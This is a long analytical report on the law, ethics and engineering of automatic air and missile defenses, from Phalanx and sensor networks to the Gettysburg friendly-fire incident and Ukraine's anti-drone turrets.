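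In November 2026, governments decided to continue work on an instrument until 2028, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty or a political statement that countries are free to ignore. The wording about existing defenses may change, because a government that would accept a broad definition in a political statement may want a narrower one in a treaty.

Automatic defenses remain subject to the general law of war, which does not exempt defensive fire. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", and it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts much of the same law. For a captain about to switch a gun to automatic near an airport, feasible precautions could include checking the flight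 schedule and narrowing the range of target speeds at which the gun will fire.

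## Why does it matter that the target is a munition and not a person?

The law of war makes people responsible for deciding whether an attack is lawful, and automatic fire makes that decision harder. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic does not know what it will shoot at or when. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, treats each automatic engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. On this view, the captain must judge in advance whether every shot the gun might take would be lawful, across the whole area it covers and for as long as it stays on. A captain can come close to meeting this demanding standard if only missiles are likely to trigger the gun.

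### Three rules, applied to a missile

The rule of distinction allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilians or their property. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Many objects qualify only temporarily. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry soldiers, the truck is a military objective during that trip but not after the army returns it. If someone activates a weapon at nine o'clock to attack trucks of that type, it might hit the same truck at noon, when a family is riding in it.

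An antiship missile does not change its status like this. The ICRC counts enemy weapons among "military objectives by nature", and a missile contributes to an attack until it hits, misses or breaks up. The advantage of destroying it depends mostly on whether it will hit something worth protecting. Phalanx's closest-approach test and Iron Dome's forecast of the landing point are both rough ways to estimate this.

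People are much harder to classify than munitions. A soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor much like one who is about to aim. Countries disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. A wounded soldier is protected but may be unable to signal anything. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target while doing so if he means to help the enemy, but not if he only wants to sell them. None of these questions arises with a missile, because it carries no one and cannot surrender.

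Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Both can be hard to estimate in an attack on a city building, but they are easier to estimate when a gun fires at a missile. The advantage is much the same each time, since the shot may save the ship and its crew, and any harm to civilians must come from the gun's effect on its surroundings. That harm is close to zero in the open ocean. It may be considerable in a harbor, because Phalanx shells can travel 5,500 m, but the captain can check a chart for civilian sites, such as a ferry terminal, before switching the gun to automatic.

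Commanders must also take feasible precautions. They have to check that the target is a military objective, choose a weapon and method that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. The ICRC argues that a weapon's speed does not excuse its user from these duties. If another weapon or method would let a person intervene to reduce civilian harm, the rules may require the commander to use it. Such an alternative usually exists against a lone, slow drone detected early, but not against a missile 2 km away. The legal case for automatic fire therefore weakens at about the point where a person has time to approve the shot.

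This reasoning holds only if the target is a missile and not a jet that moves like one. The legal rules also protect only civilians and people who are out of the fight, so they did not cover the British airmen whom a Patriot crew mistakenly shot down in 2003. Militaries have strong reasons to avoid hitting friendly aircraft, but they have to write their own safeguards against it.

### The dignity objection

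The best-known moral objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide that a person will die. *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022), from the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, cites a global survey in which opponents gave this reason most often. People often call it the dignity objection, because it holds that whoever decides a person will die should be able to understand what that death means. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) describes a more demanding version, which holds that a combatant who uses lethal force must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice, which no machine can do.

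Even someone who accepts the strictest version of this objection can accept automatic fire at missiles, because destroying a missile does not kill anyone unless something goes wrong. A more practical objection is that computers lack the judgment to reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the critics' core objection. It is also weaker when the targets are missiles, because a computer can measure their speed and course, which are good evidence of what they are.

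Shooting down a missile is easier to justify than shooting a person because it can save lives without deliberately taking any. If a ship's gun fails to fire, sailors may die, so caution can also lead to deaths. But protecting people cannot be the whole moral case for automatic fire, because a machine gun that shoots intruders at the edge of a base also protects the people inside.

### What the Red Cross wants to ban

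Since 2021, the ICRC has asked governments for a treaty that treats people and objects differently. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, as well as any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. All others could attack only objects that are military objectives by nature. The treaty would also limit how long these weapons operate, how large an area they cover and how many engagements they carry out, and would allow them only where no civilians are present. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off.

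A frigate's gun in the open ocean fits these limits well. The ICRC notes that militaries already use close-in weapons and active protection systems under human supervision. Land defenses are harder to fit within the limits because Iron Dome protects towns, and the US Army put its land-based Phalanx guns on bases that often had civilians nearby. A strict ban on automatic fire near civilians would apply in many of the places where rockets fall. Governments could write an exception for defenses against incoming munitions, but the ICRC's proposal does not specify one.

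The main precedent is the landmine, which the ICRC considers a rudimentary autonomous weapon because its victim sets it off. Governments restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, but most decided that this was not enough and agreed in 1997 on a treaty that bans mines designed for a person to trigger. Mines designed to destroy vehicles remain legal. Governments also banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not lasers that damage equipment. These treaties show that governments can agree to protect people more strictly than objects. But this approach has a weakness, because a vehicle that sets off a legal mine usually has people in it.

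The UN draft of 2026 did not go as far as the ICRC wanted. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) objected that the draft did not ban targeting people and had dropped an earlier limit to military objectives by nature. It proposed banning weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose stored target profile otherwise represents people, but still called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That month the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of humans, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

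Governments did not open treaty negotiations at their conference in November. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is therefore still a proposal in international law, although many militaries already follow it.

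### Boats with people aboard

A rule that allows attacks only on objects does not protect the people inside them. The American exemption for point defense covers "materiel targets", which can include crewed aircraft, and the ICRC's list of military objectives by nature includes tanks, warships and fighter jets. A fighter jet's target profile might consist of a radar echo, a speed and a heading, none of which represents a person. A weapon that automatically shot down crewed fighter jets could therefore comply with the ICRC's proposed ban, even if most of its successful shots killed a pilot.

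Phalanx already has a surface mode for targets with people aboard. In this mode, later versions use a thermal camera and an automatic video tracker to follow small boats, helicopters and slow aircraft by day or night, according to FAS.

Firing on a small boat raises most of the legal questions that firing on a missile avoids. A navy's patrol boat is a military objective by nature. But a civilian speedboat with a machine gun is a military objective only because of how its crew is using it, and the fishing boat beside it may look much the same on a thermal camera. The people aboard a boat could also be trying to surrender or escape the fighting.

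Operators also have more time to answer those questions. A boat traveling at 40 knots takes about 97 seconds to cover 2 km, whereas a subsonic missile takes less than 7. An operator could look at the camera image, call the boat by radio and still have time to fire. This fits the manufacturer's description of the added control stations as a way for operators to identify targets before the gun engages them. But the gun's design doesn't guarantee that they will, since Raytheon lists autonomous operation as well as "man-in-the-loop" for the same version of Phalanx. If ten boats attacked at once, an operator who took 15 seconds over each could check only six before they arrived, so a navy that expected such attacks would have some reason to automate defense against boats too.

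### Gun turrets on the border

Some militaries have bought automatic gun turrets that aim at people, and most of the evidence suggests that they still required a human to approve each shot. In 2017, SIPRI found three models of these turrets and only four countries that used or reportedly used them (Israel, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates), whereas at least 89 countries had automatic air defenses.

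The Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM, is the most informative of the three. It was originally designed to do everything itself, including questioning and warning an intruder through a loudspeaker. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. The gun still had a fully automatic mode, but the company said every current user had chosen the mode that requires human approval. DODAAM had an interest in saying so, but the buyers' request for safeguards makes the claim more believable.

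Accounts conflict about another South Korean turret, Samsung's SGR-A1. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cites several reports that it could fire without approval. Samsung denied this, and SIPRI describes a turret that alerts an operator, who then takes control. The accounts also disagree about where it was used. Velez-Green writes that several were reportedly guarding the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. According to SIPRI, South Korea never deployed the turret there because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the zone, but did test it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

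Velez-Green argues that automatic fire would be acceptable in the demilitarized zone because no civilians live there, so anyone who enters is presumably a combatant. Samsung's engineers had programmed the turret on that assumption. He adds that several groups of attackers could overwhelm an operator who has to approve each shot, and that a sniper might escape during the delay. The same arguments about time and saturation justify Phalanx, so militaries that accept them for missiles need another reason to reject automatic fire against people.

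One such reason is that a person can surrender. An intruder in an empty border zone is unlikely to be a civilian, but a North Korean soldier who walks south to defect is not a lawful target once he has clearly surrendered. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognize raised arms, though that would not help someone too badly wounded to lift them. Velez-Green accepts that a supervisor would probably be too late to prevent the first wrong shot. That shot may kill someone, whereas a missile defense system that fires at a false track may only waste an interceptor.

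Still, the turrets do not prove that militaries kept approval *because* the targets were people. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a person 2.2 km away at night. Someone running toward it at 5 m/s would need almost six minutes to come within 500 m, so the defenders can wait for an operator's approval at little risk. If militaries insisted on approval even when the target was a person and time was very short, as with Velez-Green's sniper, that would be much stronger evidence that the distinction between people and objects matters to them for its own sake.

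### What falls after an interception

Stopping a missile can also hurt people who were never its target. In July 2026, falling debris injured three people in Qatar during Iranian attacks (Gulf Times, *Three injured by falling debris after interception operations*, 2026). In September, debris from a Houthi drone killed a Yemeni and injured two other people in the Saudi province of Taif (Associated Press, *Saudi civil defense says falling debris from intercepted Houthi drone kills 1*, 2026). A few weeks later, debris from a ballistic missile injured someone in the Saudi region of Aseer (Xinhua, *1 injured, property damaged by ballistic missile debris*, 2026). These reports do not link the casualties to automatic fire, and the debris would have been just as dangerous if an officer had approved the shot. But SIPRI cites a report that one close-range defense, Israel's Trophy tank protection system,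 hurt no civilians in Gaza in 2014.

An interception can move the danger to another place. Suppose a defense breaks up a missile flying level at 200 m/s, 5,000 m above the ground. Without air resistance, a fragment would take about 32 seconds to fall and would land 6.4 km farther on. Air resistance shortens that distance, but the wreckage could still land in a different district from the one the missile was aimed at.

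The moral case for firing therefore depends partly on what the missile would have hit. Suppose debris kills one person in every 50 interceptions over a suburb. If each missile would otherwise have hit an apartment block and killed ten people, the interceptions save 500 lives for each one lost. If each would have hit an empty hangar, one person dies for every 50 hangars saved. Software that predicts only where a missile will land cannot make this comparison, which also depends on who is beneath the interception. Commanders can reduce the risk from debris in advance by setting no-fire zones over crowded districts, but the defense will then have fewer chances to stop a missile heading for people.

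### Where exactly is the line?

Campaigners who want a ban on targeting people regard that ban as the most important limit, though seldom the only one. Article 36, a British advocacy group, argues for such a ban in its 2019 briefing note *Targeting people*. The group observes that the word "lethal" in the name of the UN talks had led people to ask whether the talks were mainly, or even only, about weapons aimed at people. Human Rights Watch used a different standard in 2016, when it called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons and described the concern as a lack of "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Read literally, that standard could cover Phalanx in automatic mode, even when it fires at a missile.

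Others object that the distinction between people and objects fails when the objects contain people. A sailor can die whether an automatic gun targets him or his boat, and a drone that attacks a radar can kill the soldiers operating it. In 2018 the Red Cross wrote that ethical concerns might limit the use of autonomous weapons even against objects, depending on the danger to human life.

Much of this disagreement comes from two different reasons for drawing a line. One is that machines misjudge people, which would still allow weapons to attack anything whose military status is stable and easy to recognize, including a warship with 200 people aboard. The other is that a machine should never decide a person's death, which would rule out attacking the warship and put the line between empty and occupied objects. The table applies both reasons to several targets, assuming the weapon identifies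 them correctly.

| Target | Is its military status stable? | Are people aboard? | Acceptable if the worry is misjudgment? | Acceptable if the worry is dignity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile or armed drone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fighter jet or warship | Usually | Yes | Usually | No |
| Civilian speedboat with a gun | No | Yes | No | No |
| Person on foot | No | Not applicable | No | No |

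Heller challenges criticisms of autonomous weapons that depend on machines not being human, including the dignity objection and the claim that machines can never follow the law of war. If he is right, the line depends mainly on how often machines make mistakes, so better sensors and software could move it. Someone who accepts the dignity objection would not move the line for a more accurate machine, but would have to explain why the objection applies to a soldier on foot and not to the crew of a tank.

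## What changes when any sensor can direct any weapon?

A captain can foresee most of what an automatic Phalanx might hit because the gun searches and aims with its own radar, has a short range and protects only the ship that carries it. In networked air defense, one crew operates the radar, another operates the missile launcher, and software combines readings from many places into a single picture that both crews use. A launcher can then fire at an object that its own radar has never detected.

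### Many radars, one track

The US Navy's main network for this purpose is Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory conceived in the early 1970s. CEC ships send one another their radars' unfiltered measurements of range, bearing and elevation, as the laboratory's staff explain in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). On older data links, each ship instead calculates an object's position and reports that.

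Every ship's computer then performs the same calculation on the same data. It first converts the readings to its own coordinates, in a step called gridlock, and then merges them into a composite track that gives more weight to the more accurate sensors. If two radars measure an object's distance as $x_1$ and $x_2$, with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the standard way to combine them is

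$$\hat{x}=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose one radar puts a missile at 20,000 m with a typical error of 100 m, and another puts it at 20,090 m with a typical error of 50 m. The combined estimate is 20,072 m with an error of about 45 m, slightly smaller than the more accurate radar's error alone. The track also continues if a cliff or jamming blocks one radar.

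The same process also uses replies from aircraft to IFF queries. One ship, the net control unit, can enter identification rules for the whole group so that every ship classifies a track the same way. It can also activate rules for recommending which ship should fire.

A ship that hasn't detected the target can use the composite track to point its radar at the right spot and find it with a single look. It can also skip that step and guide its missile with another ship's readings, which the laboratory calls engagement on remote data. The Navy first did this in June 1994 near Puerto Rico, when USS Anzio fired at a drone that USS Cape St. George was tracking. That drone was an easy, high-flying target. Other shots were much harder because of jamming and drones flying just above the sea, and the laboratory reported that the missiles came within lethal distance in almost all cases.

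CEC is now on aircraft carriers, some Aegis cruisers and destroyers, and the Navy's E-2 radar planes, and the Marine Corps has a ground version, according to Kunstmann's *Cooperative Engagement Capability* (2025). Kunstmann, writing for a Navy laboratory that helped to field CEC, credits it with "flawless coordination", but tests have found problems. In 2004, tests of the airborne version found faults that shipboard tests had already revealed in 2001, although the Navy soon fixed or reduced most of them, according to DOT&E's *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*. In March 2025, when the cruiser USS Chosin practiced tracking with another ship, the exercise "revealed performance issues of both Aegis and CEC", DOT&E reported.

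### The Army's "any sensor, best weapon"

The US Army's equivalent is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). It connects Patriot launchers, Patriot radars and smaller Sentinel radars through a network of relays. Soldiers in operations centers monitor the combined picture and direct the engagements. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, describes its principle as "any sensor, best weapon". The software calculates which weapon would be most effective against each threat and, where possible, saves advanced interceptors for the targets that need them.

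Williams, the technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, also describes an offensive use. When a sensor detects an enemy launch, the network can calculate the launch site's location and send it to offensive weapons for "automated engagement or rapid-human decision". It is unclear from this wording whether a person would have to approve the shot, which matters because there may be people around the launch site.

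IBCS has had a mixed history in tests. In January 2022 the Army split its main operational test into two phases because of known software deficiencies, and testers found more during the first phase, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. The Army received approval for full production in April 2023. DOT&E classified its findings on how well the system worked, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the remaining problems were.

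Soldiers used IBCS to intercept two maneuvering cruise missiles on 2 October 2025, in the last event of a follow-on test (Sherman, 2025, *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*). This shows that the network can work, but two intercepts are weak evidence of its reliability. A system that succeeded half the time would still intercept both missiles in one test out of four. The test is even weaker evidence of how well IBCS would tell friends from enemies in a crowded sky.

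In December 2025, Poland became the first foreign country to declare a Patriot system with IBCS fully operational, according to the U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* (2025). By then, the U.S. Army was deploying production hardware to Europe and the Indo-Pacific, the manufacturer said in a release published by EDR Magazine.

Networks are also harder to test than single weapons, because each new kind of radar or launcher adds combinations to test. Five kinds of sensor and four kinds of weapon make 20 pairs, and adding a sixth kind of sensor makes 24. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) raised the concern that the Army would test its new Sentinel A4 radar separately from the key launcher it was meant to support. The radar and launcher could each pass their own tests and still fail when connected.

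### One jet, two tracks

Merging readings from several radars works only if the software correctly matches the readings that come from the same object. Suppose a cruiser and a destroyer share measurements as a friendly jet flies back toward them, 60 km from the destroyer. Each radar has a typical position error of 150 m, so the two readings usually differ by about 210 m. The software merges readings that are less than 640 m apart, about three times the usual difference, and treats readings farther apart as two aircraft.

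Now suppose the destroyer's radar is misaligned by one degree. At 60 km, that shifts the jet's reported position sideways by 60,000 × π/180, or about 1,050 m. The two ships' readings are too far apart to merge, so the software creates a second track. The jet answers the cruiser's IFF query correctly, and the software attaches the reply to the nearest track, which is the one from the cruiser's radar.

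| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Cruiser's radar | Destroyer's radar |
| Position | Correct to about 150 m | About 1 km to one side of the jet |
| Speed | 240 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Course | Toward the ships | Toward the ships |
| Friendly IFF reply | Yes | No |
| Likely interpretation | Friendly jet coming home | Missile following the jet |

A doctrine statement that applies only to tracks without a friendly reply would exclude track 1 but match track 2, even though the pilot's transponder is working perfectly. If the cruiser fires at track 2, the interceptor flies to an empty patch of sky, searches for a target with its own seeker, and may find the jet a kilometer away.

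Delays can have the same effect. If the jet is flying at 240 m/s, a reading that is four seconds old puts it 960 m behind its true position. CEC therefore keeps the ships' clocks synchronized to within microseconds.

Fixing the alignment is safer than telling the software to merge readings up to 1,500 m apart. Merging them would reunite the jet's two tracks, but if a real missile flew a kilometer from the jet, the software might merge the two and label both friendly. If 25 aircraft that both ships can see all appear about one degree out of place, the destroyer's radar is probably misaligned. Each comparison at 60 km is uncertain by about 0.2 degrees, but the average of 25 is uncertain by only 0.04 degrees, or about 40 m. CEC's gridlock process makes this kind of correction automatically, but it needs enough objects that both ships can track.

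False tracks are another problem for a network. The laboratory found that a rate of false tracks one ship could tolerate was often too high when several ships shared their data, so it added processing to remove them. If each of five ships produced two false tracks an hour and the network passed them all on, every crew would have ten an hour to deal with.

### What the supervisor loses

The area a captain must think about grows with the square of the weapon's range. A gun that reaches 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometers, and a missile that reaches 100 km covers about 31,000. With one friendly aircraft per 1,000 square kilometers, the gun's circle is nearly always empty, but the missile's contains 31 aircraft on average. A captain can order the ship's own helicopter out of the way, but can't do the same with 31 aircraft from several services and perhaps several countries. The 2023 US directive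 exempts "networked" local defenses from senior review but does not specify how large "local" can be.

Long-range missiles created much of this problem before CEC existed, but the network adds to it because the supervisor may be relying on evidence from remote sensors. The laboratory wrote in 1995 that engagement on remote data was "essentially transparent to the combat system operators", meaning that it made no extra work for them. An officer might therefore approve a shot without noticing that the ship's own radar has not detected the target. Operators could call up a display of which sensors were contributing to a track, but this would help only an officer who had time to check it and knew why it mattered.

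An error in the shared picture also reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose five ships with separate pictures each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a particular friendly jet for a missile. The chance that at least one ship makes the mistake is about 5 in 1,000, but the other four will probably be right and can object by radio. If all five use one shared classification with the same 1 in 1,000 error rate, mistakes are five times rarer, but when one occurs, every ship has the wrong picture. The shared picture is still the better choice if the crews would not have objected in time anyway, as in 1988, when the captain of USS Sides correctly identified the Iranian airliner but said nothing.

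### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. At the time, The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the loss "all the more puzzling" because the ship had far better sensors and networking than Vincennes had in 1988. The Navy's heavily redacted investigation, released a year later, describes a failing network, a crew that did not know the network was failing, and a captain who made the wrong decision.

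Gettysburg directed air defense for a group of ships led by the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, but had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew took no part in planning the group's first strike on Houthi targets in Yemen, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Houthis responded with drones and antiship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Air Force Times reported that later, as the last jets were returning, observers on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

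Several systems that could have corrected this belief were working badly:

- The IFF system had failed intermittently during the deployment. Sometimes it displayed old replies or none from the encrypted Mode 5, and sometimes the replies did not correlate with CEC, so a friendly answer might not appear on the right track.
- Link 16, the radio data link through which friendly aircraft report their own position and identity, had been degraded for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening.
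- The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land.
- The E-2D radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

Early in the deployment, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the cruiser's ability to exchange data, according to Business Insider. But the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF system was faulty. They had taken over during a shift change while the jets were flying back, and the jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts, The Washington Times (2025) reported. An operator who didn't know about the fault could easily take a missing IFF reply as evidence of an enemy, when the fault was a good reason to disregard it.

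The crew mistook two of the jets for antiship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. Within about a minute, Gettysburg launched a long-range SM-2 missile at each. The first jet was a tanker that had just refueled the second. Its two aviators assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. The pilot of the second jet accelerated with a hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

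A lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown an enemy missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the battle watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigation also found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The two launches were so close together that the admiral would have had to react very quickly.

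The captain decided to fire based on information from a faulty network, and none of the published findings suggests that Gettysburg fired automatically. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. Requiring the captain's approval did not prevent the mistake, because he was using the same faulty picture that had misled his crew. In automatic mode, the cruiser might well have fired on the same tracks, though that would have depended on doctrine statements that the Navy keeps secret.

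U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown mainly to too little joint training, poor cohesion and a crew that did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. It does not mention the IFF system or Link 16. The investigators did find that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. But a senior officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships "across the board", not only the cruiser Gettysburg. More than 30 Navy warships had fought in the region, and better training on Gettysburg alone would not have fixed the software on the others. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems with Aegis.

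### Eight minutes instead of 89 seconds

The best argument for networks is that they can give people much more time to decide. A ship's own radar gives at best about 89 seconds' warning of a subsonic sea-skimming missile. A radar plane at 6,000 m has a line of sight to the same missile from about 327 km away. The plane is unlikely to detect a small missile at that distance, but detecting it at 150 km would still give the ships more than eight minutes. An operator who needs 15 seconds per target could approve shots at 33 missiles in that time instead of 5, not counting the time interceptors need to reach their targets.

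Since the 1990s, the Navy and Army have tried to direct weapons with sensors located elsewhere. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes tests of CEC against cruise missiles beyond the horizon, and a plan to put the necessary radars on aircraft. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes a planning tool developed by the Johns Hopkins laboratory. It let commanders position up to eight cruisers so that one could shoot at a low-flying missile it might not detect itself.

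This extra time weakens the case for automatic fire. If a radar plane can give a ship eight minutes' warning, the captain can no longer say there was no time to approve the first shot. Automatic fire would still be useful against a missile that the plane failed to detect, or against a raid too large for the crew to approve in eight minutes. Commanders may also use the longer range to attack more targets instead of spending more time on each. The supervisor would then have no more time to approve each shot, even though the interceptors would have more chances to hit.

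More sensors can also correct one crew's mistake. In 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. They might have held fire if a network had shown them a track that began over Iraq an hour earlier and matched the speed and height of a returning jet. *Cooperative Engagement Capability*, a Navy briefing (Alexander, 2018), lists consistent identification and more time for decisions among CEC's benefits.

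These benefits depend on the sensors failing independently and on the crew knowing when one has failed. On Gettysburg, several sources of information were weak at once, and the new watch team did not know about one of the most important faults. Displaying "IFF unreliable" beside each unknown track might have helped more than another radar.

### Golden Dome

The largest planned network is Golden Dome, a missile defense for the whole United States. President Trump's January 2025 order calls for sensors and interceptors in space as well as defenses closer to the ground. It also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch, which is attack rather than point defense. The order does not specify which launches a person would have to approve, and there is little public detail about how far the command software will automate them.

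The strongest pressure to automate would come from interceptors in orbit meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. Suppose they burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 40 seconds to detect the missile and establish a track, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it. That leaves 40 seconds for all human and automated decisions combined. An officer on duty could approve the shot in that time but could hardly investigate a doubtful track or reach the president.

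The defense of Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, is a smaller network that already has working parts. Army Recognition reports that IBCS will be its core command system, and DOT&E reported that the Aegis system built for the island has intercepted a medium-range ballistic missile in a test. One advantage for automatic fire on Guam is that ballistic missiles move very differently from the airliners that serve the island. For Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, the harmless objects most like missiles would be rockets carrying satellites, which countries and companies launch hundreds of times a year. Most of those launches are announced in advance, so planners could load the schedule into the network, but any launch missing from it would have to be identified in the same 40 seconds.

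## Do cheap drones push automatic fire beyond its old limits?

Air defense crews in Ukraine face huge numbers of cheap drones, whereas Golden Dome's planners worry about a small number of very expensive missiles. Russia launched more than 2,100 missiles and 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, an article from the Ukrainian state-run outlet UNITED24 Media. That is about 8 missiles and 230 drones a day.

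Drones don't fit the old conditions for automatic fire well. Phalanx's threat tests work because few harmless things fly fast and low straight at a warship. A propeller-driven attack drone is about as fast as a light aircraft, and a small quadcopter can look like a bird on radar. Drones also often share airspace with friendly drones, helicopters and private planes. Defenders have minutes to check what a lone, slow drone is, so the case for automation depends more on the number of drones, cost and workload than on how little time there is to react.

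### What numbers and cost can justify

Cost is a good reason to use cheap weapons against drones, but it has little bearing on who should approve the shot, because a bullet costs the same whether or not a person approves it. Using scarce air defense missiles on jet-powered attack drones is a poor trade. Ukrainian experts put the price of such a drone at $100,000 to $200,000, UNITED24 Media reports, while Sky Sentinel, an automated machine-gun turret, costs about $150,000 and can fire again the next night.

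The workload argument is better, though operators would spend most of their time waiting rather than approving shots. Approving a shot at each of the 63,000 drones would take about 260 hours at 15 seconds each, less than seven weeks of one person's working time. Sky Sentinel's developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. With one operator per turret and three shifts a day, that is 30 to 90 people. If the computer searches the sky and alerts an operator only when it finds something, one person might cover five turrets, and the city would need 6 to 18 people.

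Automatic detection and aiming account for all of that saving, and a person can still approve each shot. Approving each shot becomes difficult when several turrets under the same operator find targets at once. A commander then has to choose whether to add operators, approve the drones as a group or let the turrets fire by themselves.

### Jet drones and the return of the six-second decision

In late summer 2026, Russia began using jet-powered drones in large numbers against Kyiv. These drones can leave Ukraine's mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. The argument that humans have too little time to approve each target is weak against slow drones, but it therefore applies again to some of the new ones.

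Six seconds is too short for a person to find a drone, identify it and aim a gun. But the crew may be able to decide earlier. Suppose a jet drone flies at 150 m/s and a radar detects it 15 km from a turret that can hit targets at 1.5 km. The drone takes 90 seconds to come within range and then 10 seconds to reach the turret. An operator could use the 90 seconds to check the track and authorize the gun to fire at that one drone, leaving the software to aim and choose when to fire. Under US definitions this would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. Automatic fire becomes hard to avoid only if the radar detects the drone late or too many drones arrive together.

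Ukraine's defenses still stop a smaller share of jet drones than of slow ones. About a third of the jets got through in October (Katola, 2026, *From laser to F-16 cannon*). In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of jet drones and neutralized 91 percent of other drones, according to the General Staff (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jets were not shot down, and roughly 70 other drones were not neutralized. The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jets at 80 percent in early December but called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). These rates cover missiles, aircraft and guns together, so they cannot show how much automation helped.

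### Who approves the shot?

Ukraine's automated turrets are the nearest thing to a cheap Phalanx on land. An Air Force spokesman told national television that they had shot down their first jet-powered drones by early October (Farrell 2026, *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*). Twelve turrets were then deployed where jet drones were most active, including around Kyiv.

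A radar gives Sky Sentinel the drone's rough position, and a camera then finds the drone. The software tracks it, estimates its speed and path, and calculates how far ahead to aim. If a bullet needs 1.5 seconds to reach a drone crossing at 150 m/s, the gun has to aim 225 m in front of it, which is very hard to judge by eye. The gun can aim much closer to the drone when it is flying almost straight at the gun. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), an Air Force reserve officer described turrets catching jet drones on their final approach, and the shorter aiming distance may be one reason they can.

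The spokesman said that AI had "eliminated human error". That could be roughly true of aiming, but an accurate gun can still shoot at the wrong aircraft. UNITED24 Media writes that the operator "simply monitors the system", which could describe a gun that fires by itself under supervision or one that aims by itself and waits for an order, so it is unclear whether these turrets fire automatically.

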